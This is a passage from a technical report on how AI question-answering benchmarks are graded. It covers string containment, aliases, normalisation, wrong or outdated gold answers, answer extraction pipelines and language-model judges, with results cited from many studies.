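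The simplest fix is to cap the number of extra words. The three-token cap in *Measurement Under Selection* would reject the long response about Roy, which has seven words besides the gold answer. But it would accept "Roy, succeeding Prafulla Chandra Ghosh" and "Leeds, not York", because a model can put the gold name in the wrong role in very few words.

### Changed answers and reasoning traces

If a response gives two answers in turn, graders usually use the last one. *xFinder* (2024), which uses language models to extract answers for grading, instructs the extractor to return the second answer if the response rejects its first after detailed calculation.

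The simplest version uses no model and searches only the last line, the last sentence or the last number. It rejects "York. Sorry, I meant Leeds" when the gold answer is York, but it depends on the response ending with its answer. For "Ann has 12 eggs, which is 5 more than Bob", a last-number rule returns 5 when the answer is 12. *Inference for Reasoning Models* warns that its final-number scorer must not pick up intermediate arithmetic, and describes one version of that scorer as confounded. Chat models can also end with something other than an answer. Some of the Bing Chat responses that Wang and colleagues collected ended by asking whether the user wanted to know more, and the researchers deleted those questions before grading. Otherwise, a grader that searched only the last sentence would have missed the answer.

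Visible reasoning makes this kind of false positive more likely, because a model may consider the gold answer before choosing a different one. If the evaluation software stores the reasoning and the answer as one string, a containment check searches both. The fix is to grade only the text after the marker that closes the reasoning.

That fails if the model runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning, because the response then has no closing marker or final answer. The grader should mark such a response wrong instead of searching the whole text. GEB-Bench does this for responses that exhaust their output budget. The error from searching the whole text can be large enough to be mistaken for a real effect. In one of Tran's runs with Qwen3, a reasoning model, the output limit cut off the responses, and 40 of 200 answers seemed to go from wrong to right when the user asked again. The median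 across Tran's combinations of models and datasets was 2 in 200. Tran withdrew the Qwen3 result after extracting the answers from the text that follows the reasoning.

### Right answers with false additions

If the gold answer is York, the response "York, the capital of Scotland" gives the right city but adds a false claim about it. A binary grader must mark the whole response correct or incorrect, and neither mark describes it well. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) instead sort responses into eight classes by their relation to the gold answer and the question.

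The table below lists the classes from best to worst, with the first three tied. The responses are invented, and all answer "Name two planets larger than Earth", for which the only stored answer is "Jupiter and Saturn".

| Class | Response | Whole-word containment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Jupiter and Saturn | 1 |
| Equivalent | Saturn and Jupiter | 0 |
| Alternative-correct | Uranus and Neptune | 0 |
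| Overinclusive-valid | Jupiter and Saturn, both gas giants | 1 |
| Partial | Jupiter | 0 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Jupiter and Saturn, and also Mars | 1 |
| Invalid | Mars and Venus | 0 |
| Contradictory | Jupiter and Saturn are both smaller than Earth | 1 |

Containment gives the same mark to an exact answer, an answer with a false addition, and a contradiction that repeats the gold string. It also scores that contradiction higher than two kinds of fully correct answers. Better aliases could get "Saturn and Jupiter" marked correct, but they would not fix the last row, because the answer there already contains the gold string.

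Short responses seldom contain false additions. Yotkova and colleagues had people label 2,997 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B. Of these, 552 combined a correct answer with valid extra information, 29 combined a correct answer with incorrect information, and 17 were contradictory. The prompt had asked for concise answers of at most three sentences, so these counts are weak evidence of how often longer responses go wrong. A length cap strict enough to reject every response with an addition would have removed about 19 responses with valid additions for each one with a false addition.

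Evaluators also have to decide whether a false addition makes a correct answer wrong. Yotkova and colleagues rank such an answer below a partial answer but above an invalid one. The judge prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* allows extra information if the final answer remains clearly correct and nothing contradicts it. Under that rule, a judge would probably accept "York, founded in 1066", since the false date doesn't change which city the response gives. An evaluator who cares about the accuracy of the whole response would reject it.

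No string rule can find these errors, because the false part may use any words. Yotkova and colleagues paired answers that had valid additions with answers that had false ones, and tested how often each metric scored the valid answer higher. Three word-overlap metrics did so in 28–36% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Their own metric did so in 69% of pairs. It restates the gold answer and the response as full sentences, then uses a language-inference model to estimate how far each follows from the other.

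## Right answers that do not contain the gold answer

String graders reject right answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the graders that Wang and colleagues used (exact match for FiD, containment for the four language models) wrongly rejected 14.7% of all answers and wrongly accepted 1.1%. Each wrongly rejected answer was right but in a form that the benchmark didn't list. Containment fully solves this problem only when the answer has the exact gold string with other words around it.

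### Twelve systems regraded by hand

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examines answers from 12 systems to 301 questions drawn at random from Natural Questions. Ten of the systems retrieved passages and gave short answers. The other two were InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, prompted once with no examples (zero-shot) and once with 64 example questions and answers (few-shot).

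Two of the researchers graded the 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. They didn't know which system had written an answer or whether it was the gold answer, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 pairs, so a third person graded those and the majority decided.

| System | EM | People | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 41.9 |
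| EMDR² (highest EM score) | 53.2% | 73.1% | 19.9 |
| DPR (smallest rise) | 45.9% | 58.8% | 12.9 |

Every system scored higher when people graded its answers than under EM, and the ten retrieval systems gained 18 points on average. The two versions of InstructGPT were 21 points apart under EM but only 4 points apart under human grading. Much of the gap under EM was probably due to style, because the 64 examples showed one version how to answer briefly. These systems are long obsolete, but the reasons their correct answers were rejected still apply.

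Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 right answers that EM had rejected. The last column below is an assessment of whether containment would accept them.

| Difference from the gold answer | Example pair | Share | Does containment help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer inside an explanation | "1995" / "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | 10.1% | Yes |
| Words added or dropped | "citizens" / "ordinary citizens" | 11.4% | If the response is the longer one |
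| Another name for the same thing | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" / "B. R. Ambedkar" | 9.3% | Rarely |
| Synonyms, elaborations and punctuation | "a virtual reality simulator" / "a virtual reality world" | 19.5% | Rarely |
| Coarser or finer detail | "1960" / "July 4, 1960" | 15.0% | If the response is the finer one |
| Questions with several or multi-part answers | "between 1881 and 1885" / "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885" | 20.6% | If the response includes a stored answer |
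| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | "K'iche" / "Mestizos" | 14% | Rarely |

That leaves less than 1% for numbers written in different ways, which are much more common in some newer benchmarks.

Comparing results across studies gives a rough idea of how much containment reduces grading error. Zero-shot InstructGPT was text-davinci-003, which Wang and colleagues also tested under the name GPT-3.5. It scored 14.6% by EM on all 3,610 questions in the Natural Questions set. On the 3,020 questions that Wang and colleagues kept, it scored 50.7% by containment and 65.5% by human judgement. The questions and prompts weren't identical, but containment seems to have closed about 36 points of the gap between EM and human judgement and left about 15.

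Regular expressions can accept more right answers, because one pattern can cover many wordings. The pattern `(July 4,? )?1960`, for example, makes the day and month optional. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven of the 12 systems on 444 TREC contest questions whose gold answers are patterns. The systems' scores were still 9.9 points higher on average under human grading than under pattern matching.

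### Names and missing aliases

A forecasting question in Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues' *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) has the gold answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A model might reply "the FBI", "F.B.I." or "the Federal Bureau of Investigations (FBI)". Whole-word containment rejects all three. Raw containment accepts the third, but only because "investigations" contains "investigation". Adding the alias "FBI" fixes all three, provided normalisation deletes full stops. "F.B.I." still fails with a grader that only lowercases, such as Inspect's `includes()`.

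Spelling rules can't match two names for the same thing if they are spelled nothing alike. When asked what Beijing used to be called, one system correctly answered "Jicheng", but the gold answer was "Peking". Someone has to know both names and store them as accepted answers.

Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, automated this step with knowledge bases, which are databases of facts about people, places and things. An entry usually lists alternative names, so a program can find the entry for a gold answer and copy those names into the alias list. This raised EM scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. But a longer alias list can never lower a score, so the rise alone doesn't show that the grading improved. Si and colleagues also had people check that the added answers were valid, which is better evidence.

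Alias expansion works only for answers that have an entry in a knowledge base. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that knowledge bases are unlikely to include numerical answers or common phrases, and that the gold string may not match the entry's name. Their annotators accepted "Typically, no" and "not required in all jurisdictions" as equivalent, but no database lists them as aliases. *CFMatch* (2024) trains a classifier to judge whether two answers are equivalent. It can also expand both the gold answer and the response using Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, though users can turn this off to save resources.

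### What a short alias costs

Under containment, short aliases match the most right answers but also the most wrong ones. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) takes "Shakespeare" and "The Bard" from Wikidata as other names for William Shakespeare. "Shakespeare" is a sensible alias, but "The Bard" normalises to "bard", so whole-word containment would accept "Robert Burns, the Bard of Ayrshire", and raw containment would accept any reply that mentions Lombardy.

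The trade-off is often harder to avoid. Suppose the question is "Which US president ordered Operation Desert Storm in 1991?" and the gold answer is "George H. W. Bush". The table shows how whole-word containment grades four responses as the alias list grows.

| Response | Right? | Gold answer only | With "George Bush" | With "Bush" as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Bush | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
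| George H.W. Bush | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| President Bush | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| George W. Bush | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second response fails at first because of a missing space. Normalisation turns "H. W." into "h w" but "H.W." into "hw". The alias "Bush" removes the last two false negatives but also matches the wrong president. Adding "George HW Bush" and "President Bush" instead would be better here, because they match the right answers without matching "George W. Bush". However, "President Bush" would still match "the son of President Bush".

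If a new alias makes the grader accept $T$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones that it had rejected, the number of grading errors changes by $W - T$. The reported accuracy over $N$ responses rises by $(T + W)/N$, even if the alias adds more errors than it removes. An evaluator should therefore regrade the stored responses with the new alias and read the ones whose marks changed.

*Prompting as Probing* (2022), which uses language models to fill in knowledge bases, runs into the same ambiguity when it looks up a model's answer among Wikidata's aliases, because several entries can share an alias. The program considers only entries of the right type and favours those with more recorded facts, on the assumption that these are likelier answers. For the answer "Bush", this would separate the presidents from the shrub, but it would favour the president with more recorded facts, whatever the question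 was.

### Dates, numbers and mixed formats

Wang and colleagues give the example of a game whose stored release date is "8 September 2010". A model answered "September 8, 2010", and the containment check marked it wrong because, after normalisation, the two dates have the same three words in a different order.

A program can generate the common formats from one stored date and add them all as aliases. Purely numeric formats need care, because 08/09/2010 is 8 September in Britain and August 9 in the United States. Searching for the day, month and year separately would handle any order, but for a gold answer of 8 September 2010 it would also accept "announced on 8 March 2010 and released on 12 September".

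Aliases can cover numerical variants such as "seven" and "7", and perhaps "5 km" and "5,000 metres", but they can't list every acceptable rounding. Annotators in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues accepted "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as equivalent, and even "1524" and "the 16th century". Raw containment allows extra decimal places by accident. If the gold answer is "3.14", the response "3.14159" passes because, with punctuation removed, "314159" contains "314", but "3,140" passes too. If the gold answer is "3.14159", the response "3.14" fails. Comparing the values within a tolerance works better, although the grader must first extract the number.

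These problems add up in a benchmark that mixes formats. *MemLens* has 789 questions, and three groups of them illustrate how standard string matching would fail:

- Its 79 date questions ask for the form YYYY/MM/DD. Normalisation turns "2024/01/15" into "20240115", which doesn't match "January 15, 2024".
- Its 91 questions about which of two periods was longer have the gold answer "A" or "B". Normalisation deletes "A" as an article and leaves an empty string, as it does with the band name The The.
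- Its 90 unanswerable questions have the gold answer "NOT_MENTIONED", but the prompt tells models to reply "Insufficient information".

The last mismatch alone would have a large effect. With 32,000 tokens of context, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each got 97.8% of the unanswerable questions right, according to the benchmark's language-model judge. Searching for the stored string would mark all of those refusals wrong and take about 11 points off each model's overall score. An easy fix is to search for the expected refusal phrase instead. When the researchers did this, the marks agreed with people's on 95.9% of the answers in the runs they checked.

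Dates were harder even for a rule that recognized several formats. The judge accepted and the rule rejected 8.6% of the date answers, and the reverse happened on 3.1%. Not all of the 8.6% were false negatives, because the judge was lenient. In a separate check of 484 answers from across the benchmark, it accepted 29 that people rejected and rejected two that people accepted.

### Coarser and finer answers

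A model asked when the United States added the 50th star to its flag could correctly answer "1960" or "July 4, 1960". Containment accepts both if the gold answer is "1960", but rejects the year alone if the gold answer is "July 4, 1960". Benchmark makers can therefore avoid some false negatives by storing the least detailed answer they would accept. However, containment then misses errors in the finer detail, such as the wrong date in "January 3, 1960".

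This doesn't help when answers at different levels of detail share no words. Kamalloo and colleagues counted both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as correct answers to a question about where the Citrus Bowl, an American football game, takes place. The stadium is in Orlando, but neither string contains the other.

How much detail an answer needs also depends on the question. The annotation guidelines from Wang and colleagues accept "Canada" as the answer to where a programme about Oak Island was filmed, and "1840s" as the answer to when people first used the term "social justice". If a question calls for an exact date or a particular city, every part of the answer has to be right. A string grader doesn't use the question, so the benchmark's makers have to build these decisions into each alias list.

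### Punctuation and accents

Deleting hyphens joins words, as with "York-born", so "s-block", a region of the periodic table, becomes "sblock" and doesn't match "s block". Replacing hyphens with spaces fixes this, but then "P-A-D-A-W-A-N", another answer from the same study, doesn't match the gold answer "Padawan", as it would if the hyphens were deleted. A grader can try both methods and accept the response if either produces a match.

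The usual recipe also keeps accents, so "Beyonce" doesn't match "Beyoncé". Stripping accents solves this in English but merges some pairs of words in other languages, such as the Spanish "papá" (dad) and "papa" (potato). A computer can also store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two versions look the same on screen but don't match. Converting both strings to the same standard Unicode form fixes this. Curly apostrophes need their own rule, because Python's standard punctuation list includes only the straight one. Code that relies on that list turns "O'Neill" into "oneill" but leaves the apostrophe in "O’Neill".

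### Languages that change the ending of the answer

In many languages, a name changes its form when it appears in a sentence. The Polish for Warsaw is "Warszawa", but "She was born in Warsaw" is "Urodziła się w Warszawie". Raw and whole-word containment both reject that sentence, although they would accept a bare "Warszawa". Turkish adds an ending to the name instead. "In Ankara" is "Ankara'da", which normalises to "ankarada", so only raw containment accepts it. Evaluators can store the inflected forms as aliases, reduce every word to its dictionary form before matching, or ask models for the bare name.

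The level of politeness can also change the wording of a correct answer. *LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) tests models in 20 Indonesian languages, three of them in both formal and casual registers. In one example sentence, "Muawiyah and his soldiers" is "Muawiyah lan prajuritipun" in formal Javanese and "Muawiyah karo prajurite" in casual Javanese. If the benchmark stored only one of these as the gold answer, containment would reject the other.

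Aji and Cohn grade answers to their open questions by checking whether they contain the gold answer. They suspected that this might be too strict, so they also had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers from 1 to 5 and divided each score by five. They report a similar trend across languages and models, in charts without exact figures.

The heights of the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because a completely wrong answer gets 1 from the judge and therefore counts as 20%. If a share $p$ of the answers is completely right and the rest are completely wrong, the judge's average is

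$$0.2 + 0.8p.$$

When containment gives a score of 10%, a judge that agrees with it on every answer gives 28%, so a gap between the two scores does not measure false negatives. Aji and Cohn also question whether the judge is reliable in languages with little training data, so only labels from speakers of those languages could show how many right answers containment missed.

### Incomplete and wrong gold answers

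Some questions have more right answers than the benchmark lists, and others are ambiguous. Better normalisation can't fix either problem. One question in Natural Questions asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. The US Postal Service is a correct answer but wasn't among the gold answers. Another asks for strict nature reserves in the Philippines, and its gold answers include only six locations, far from a complete list. An example of an ambiguous question is "When does the next episode of iZombie air?", which has a different right answer each week.

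When the gold answer is wrong, the grader accepts the wrong response and rejects the right one. Kamalloo and colleagues found that the gold answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche" instead of "Mestizos". Wang and colleagues found a question about a character's death in *Gossip Girl* whose gold answer was a single opening bracket, which normalisation turns into an empty string.

Wang and colleagues discarded 16% of the questions in their Natural Questions set but only 3% of those in their TriviaQA set. They kept questions whose only fault was an untrue gold answer, and graded against that answer. This may partly explain why *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the answers Wang and colleagues labelled incorrect are factually correct.

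Wrong gold answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the gold answers are wrong, and a model is just as likely to answer those questions correctly as the others. This example leaves out all other grading errors, including the rare case where a model gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark.

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Share of reported failures that are really right |
|---|---|---|
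| 60% | 57% | 7% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 49% |

Nearly all of the weaker model's reported failures are real, but about half of the stronger model's are errors in the benchmark. A reported failure by the stronger model therefore doesn't reliably show that it didn't know the answer.

### Outdated gold answers

A gold answer can also become wrong after the benchmark is written. *CFMatch* gives the example of a 2016 dataset that lists "Burj Khalifa" as the world's tallest building. If a taller building opens, a model trained before the opening will still output "Burj Khalifa" and pass, while a model trained afterwards may name the new building and fail.

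Stale gold answers therefore lower newer models' scores more. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly as of their training dates. The gold answers were current when the older model was trained, but the correct answers to 5% of the questions changed before the newer one was trained. If each model's correct answers are spread evenly over the questions, the newer model gives the current answer to 90% of the changed questions and loses 4.5 points for doing so. The older model scores 90% and the newer one 85.5%, but grading against current answers would reverse these scores.

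Under containment matching, this penalty depends on how much a model writes. A newer model that gives only the new building's name is marked wrong. If it adds that the building took the record from the Burj Khalifa, it is marked right, because the response includes the old gold answer.

Updating the gold answers keeps the questions current, but new scores can't be compared with old ones unless someone regrades the old responses. Adding a date to the question, such as "as of January 2016", keeps the old gold answer valid. The question then tests whether a model can give the answer that was correct on that date. This is fair to both models, but the newer one no longer gets credit for answers that reflect later changes.

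## The case for extracting a short answer first

With chat models, much of the trouble in string grading comes from comparing a short reference with a long text. Supporters of extraction therefore want the model to commit to a short answer, and they grade only that. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the grade as one function inside another:

$$\text{grade}(q, r, a) = \psi(\varepsilon(q, r),\, a)$$

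The extractor $\varepsilon$ takes the question $q$ and the response $r$ and returns the final answer. The comparison $\psi$ then checks whether that answer is equivalent to the gold answer $a$.

The idea of grading only a short answer is older than chat models. In the first TREC question-answering contests, a system could return a snippet of text that contained the answer. In 2002 the organisers instead required a string containing only the complete answer. Assessors labelled a response "inexact" if it added other words to a correct answer or left part of it out, and inexact responses earned no credit. If the correct answer was "York", for example, "York in 1934" would be inexact. Human assessors decided which words were extra, but an automatic grader needs a program to remove them.

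### Ways to get a short answer

The simplest way to get a short answer is to tell the model to reply with the entity alone, which leaves nothing to extract. Fastowski and colleagues did this before their audit, which found no errors. That instruction doesn't suit a model that needs to work through the question in its visible reply, so evaluators often let it write freely and ask for the answer in a marked place at the end.

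The marker can be a phrase, a tag or a box. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) asks for the answer after "The final answer is:" and splits the output at that phrase. Models sometimes reword it, so the program also tries close variants, then strips bold marks and other wrappers. Maths evaluations often use the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, but the answer inside can contain braces too. If the model writes `\boxed{\frac{11}{2}}`, a search that stops at the first closing brace returns `\frac{11`. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) counts opening and closing braces to find the one that closes the box.

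Regular expressions usually do the searching, in a fixed order of priority. The extractor in *SEPAL* (2026) works roughly like this:

```
extract(response):
    delete the model's reasoning block
    for each group of patterns, most explicit first:
        if anything matches, return the last match
    return "invalid"
```

The extractor's developers test it on explanations that use "yes" or "no" in passing, to make sure it doesn't mistake those words for the answer.

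A second model can replace the patterns. *xFinder* fine-tunes small models that receive the question, the response, the type of answer and the list of possible answers, and return one item from the list or "No valid answer". On tasks outside its training data, the smallest version extracted the answer correctly 93.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the best set of regular expressions and 69.6% for GPT-4. An open question like "Where was Judi Dench born?" doesn't come with a list of possible answers, so the extractor has to copy the answer out of the response. *REST* (2025) uses a prompt with this instruction.

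*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called Answer Regeneration. This method gives the question and the full response back to the model, adds "Answer:", and grades the short text the model writes next.

### One hedged response, stage by stage

Suppose the prompt asks for a last line that begins "Exact answer:", and the model produces this invented response:

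> *(reasoning)* Leeds? No, that was someone else. Probably York.
>
> Many people assume that Judi Dench was born in London. I'm not certain, but I think it was York, where her father worked as a doctor.
>
> Exact answer: **York, England** (probably)

| Stage | What remains | What the stage discards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | The last two paragraphs | "Leeds" |
| Keep the text after the last marker | **York, England** (probably) | "London", the father's job, "I'm not certain" |
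| Have a second model copy out the answer | York, England | "probably", the bold marks |
| Normalise | york england | Capitals and the comma |

Suppose a response mentions Leeds, London and York but gives York as its final answer. A containment check on the full response would accept it if the gold answer were any of the three. Extracting the short answer first means only York can match, which removes most of the false positives from negations, rival candidates and abandoned guesses.

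The pipeline also discards information an evaluator may care about. It removes both hedges, so this response gets the same mark as a confident one. The mark would be the same even if the second paragraph had argued for London or called York the capital of Scotland. Exact match also rejects a correctly extracted "york england" unless the alias list includes it.

### Comparison rules by answer type

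Once the answer is short, the grader can compare it by value instead of by spelling. Hassan, Akbulut and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints*, did this for two sets of 100 questions, each about a Turkish report of just over 100 pages. Turkish word endings and varied number and date formats made exact matching a poor fit. Before running any model, they gave each question a rule based on its answer type. The table shows rules of this kind with invented examples.

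| Answer type | Rule | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year or exact count | Same number | "in 1934" for 1934 | "1935" |
| Ratio, percentage or rounded decimal | Within a small tolerance | "33.33%" for 33.3% | "35%" |
| Date | Same day, month and year in any format | "September 8, 2010" for 8 September 2010 | "8 March 2010" |
| Name or keyword | One of the listed forms | "York, England", if listed | "New York" |
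| Yes or no | Same category | "Yes, it did" for yes | "No" |
| Abstention | The reply says that the evidence doesn't give the answer | "The report has no such figure" | Any figure |

Years and counts need their own rule because a tolerance that suits measurements is far too loose for them. The grading prompt in *CompassVerifier* (2025) allows a 1% difference for floating-point numbers. If a grader applied that tolerance to Judi Dench's birth year, it would accept any year from 1915 to 1953.

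An abstention has no gold string to search for, and questions that called for one made up a fifth of each Turkish question set. Grading these questions separately showed that a model called Kocdigital answered 19 of 30 easy questions correctly but abstained on only 9 of the 20 questions that had no answer in the first report.

Hassan and colleagues also ran each rule on its own expected answer before grading any model. This catches rules that reject the expected answer, but it doesn't show which wrong answers a rule accepts. Type rules still need extraction, because a numeric rule has to pick the right number. After the researchers removed the reasoning text, final answers averaged 207 characters for one model and 44 for another.

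### How far the extraction rule moves a score

The clearest test is to keep the responses fixed and change only the extractor. *Inference for Reasoning Models* did this with 1,319 responses from Qwen3-8B to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign gave 54.6% because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

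Jo and colleagues tested extraction on TriviaQA, whose short factual answers are closer to the subject of this report. They extracted answers with either a regular expression for phrases like "the answer is" or Answer Regeneration, then graded both sets by string matching. Regeneration raised the scores of all five models, by 2.8 to 20.2 points. More false positives could also raise scores, but people checked 100 of the regenerated answers from Qwen3-32B and agreed with all 65 that the string match had accepted. With 95% confidence, the false-acceptance rate among accepted answers is therefore no higher than about 4.5%.

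Chen and colleagues checked several rule-based frameworks against labelled responses. On short-answer questions, LM Evaluation Harness graded 44.5% of responses correctly, OpenAI's Simple Evals 55.3% and Math-Verify 71.9%. These figures combine extraction and comparison errors, and Math-Verify was used outside its intended domain of mathematical expressions. Still, putting an extractor in front of a string match is clearly not enough to make it accurate.

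An extractor's rule can also differ from the prompt's. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark's prompt required a coded severity rating on the final line, but its extractor took the last rating anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them yielded a rating.

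Failure rates are much lower when models follow a simple format. In *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), final-number extraction and a language-model judge agreed on 97% of the GSM8K answers checked. *LogicSkills* (2026) reports 98–99% accuracy for its model-based extractor on 100 cases, although a person reviewed only the five flagged cases and ten others. Most of the published rates come from maths, logic and multiple choice, where answers have a predictable form and are easier to find than a place name in the middle of a sentence.

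### Missing, cut-off and repeated answers

Every extractor needs a policy for responses in which it finds nothing, and published evaluations use at least three:

- *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts them as incorrect, but reports them separately from wrong answers and crashes.
- *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them from the score.
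- *ABCD* (2026) picks one of the multiple-choice options at random.

Suppose a model is asked $N$ questions, $n$ answers are extracted, and $c$ of those are right. Counting extraction failures as wrong gives an accuracy of $c/N$, and dropping them gives $c/n$. The choice hardly matters if failures are rare, as in the study that excluded them, which lost only 71 of 102,048 responses. But Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark task with 1,000 questions on which Gemma-4 gave only two answers that could be extracted. Both were right, so the benchmark, which drops failures, scored the model at 100%. Counting every question gave it 0.2%.

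Counting extraction failures as wrong also biases scores, because it lowers them more for stronger models. If extraction fails on a fraction $e$ of both right and wrong responses, a model with true accuracy $t$ scores $t(1-e)$. With $e = 10\%$, a model at 95% loses 9.5 points and a model at 40% loses 4. Failures on wrong answers don't change the score, because those responses would have been marked wrong anyway. This is why OpenCompass, the best of the regex-based frameworks in *xFinder*, graded 88.7% of responses correctly while extracting 74.4% of the answers correctly.

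Some evaluators recheck rejected responses by hand. In *GEMS* (2026), people inspected every response that the script had marked wrong and gave credit if the script had missed a clearly stated answer. This removed false negatives, but nobody inspected the accepted responses, so the review could only raise the score.

When a prompt asks for the answer last, a response can be cut off before it gets there. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of its responses. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2% and almost no responses were cut off. String matching doesn't distinguish a cut-off response from a wrong one, so the evaluator has to record why each response stopped.

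In an extreme case found by Berriche and colleagues, a benchmark allowed GPT-5.4 five tokens per answer, which was below the provider's minimum, so every request failed. The extractor then searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough correct ones to give the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

Taking the last of several marked answers can also select the wrong one. The few-shot models in *Decoding-Level Taboo* sometimes answered a multiple-choice question and then invented another question, so the first answer was the right one to take. For unmarked answers, *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) accepts a match only if it is the only one in the response.

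### Extractors that correct the answer

A model used as an extractor may be able to answer the question itself. If a response mentions York but gives Leeds as its final answer, the extractor might return "York" because it is correct. To prevent this, *REST* instructs the model to copy the final answer even if it is incorrect. In contrast, *Promptception* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to infer the most likely intended answer when a regular expression finds no valid option.

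Higher scores don't prove that a model extracts answers better than a regular expression does. In one set of five comparisons in *REST*, scores were between 0.9 and 5 points higher with the model-based extractor. Some of that gain probably came from answers that the patterns had missed, but the scores alone can't rule out that the extractor also corrected some wrong answers.

A model's score can depend on which model restates its answers. In a test by Jo and colleagues, R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when it restated its own answers, and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. Qwen3-8B may have read the reasoning more accurately, or it may have corrected some of the answers. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test both to answer and to restate, but they acknowledge that the restated answer can still differ from the one in the response.

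For open questions, a program can check that the extracted string appears word for word in the response. This blocks answers the extractor invented, but not ones it chose wrongly, such as "York" in the example above. An evaluator can also have people extract answers from a sample of responses without seeing the gold answers, and count how often the extractor turned a wrong answer into a right one.

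### Does the format change what the test measures?

The most serious objection to extraction is that format instructions may make models perform worse. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked models to answer maths, science and logic questions in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Among open-weight models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% when the prompt requested a format. Forcing valid output during generation lowered it slightly further, to 55.7%. Three of the four closed models showed no average loss from the request itself.

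This is only weak evidence against a final "Exact answer:" line, because the formats in the study wrapped the whole response, including the reasoning, and the questions took more working out than a question about someone's birthplace. Lee and colleagues also found a remedy much like extraction. When the model answered freely and reformatted its answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in two. Grading errors also caused some of the apparent loss. On the maths questions, their rule-based extraction kept missing correct answers inside the markup, so they switched to a language-model judge, which reduced the measured loss.

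The other worry is that requiring a marked answer tests instruction following instead of knowledge. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) asks for answers in a box, and its extractor failed on 98% of Gemma-3-4B-It's Korean responses but only 13% of its English ones. The paper counts these failures as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in each language. *xFinder* argues that a test of knowledge and reasoning shouldn't penalize a model for its format. *xFinder* has the better argument for factual questions, but reporting the extraction failure rate separately gives readers information about both knowledge and instruction following.

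Berriche and colleagues traced one set of failures to a placeholder in the prompt's answer template. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder into its response, and three other models returned mostly empty or irrelevant text. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers from all four models.

Extraction doesn't solve the problem of missing aliases. Even if the extractor correctly returns "Jicheng", the comparison step rejects it if the benchmark stores only "Peking". If the gold answer is "York", checking whether the extracted text contains it, rather than equals it, accepts "York, England" but also wrongly accepts "New York", which an equality check would reject.

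## The case for letting a language model judge the match

Extraction can cut a response down to "Jicheng", but the grader still has to recognize that Jicheng and Peking are the same city. Supporters of language-model judges argue that whether two answers match depends on their meaning, so the grader has to interpret them.

A judge can also use the question to decide whether an answer matches. On the Desert Storm question, it can accept "President Bush" and reject "George W. Bush", even if neither is listed as an alias. It can accept "1960" when the question asks for a year and reject it when the question asks for an exact date.

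### Judging with and without the gold answer

A reference-based judge compares the response with the gold answer, while a reference-free judge is given only the question and the response and has to determine whether the response is right. If a model answers that Judi Dench was born in Leeds and the gold answer is York, the reference-free judge has to supply her birthplace itself. The reference-based judge only has to detect that Leeds and York are different places, so it can grade questions that it couldn't answer.

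Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the difference formally. Let $A_q$ be the set of all correct answers to the question $q$, and let $a$ be the gold answer. For a response $r$, the two judges test different conditions:

$$\text{reference-free: } r \in A_q \qquad\qquad \text{reference-based: } r \equiv a \text{ given } q$$

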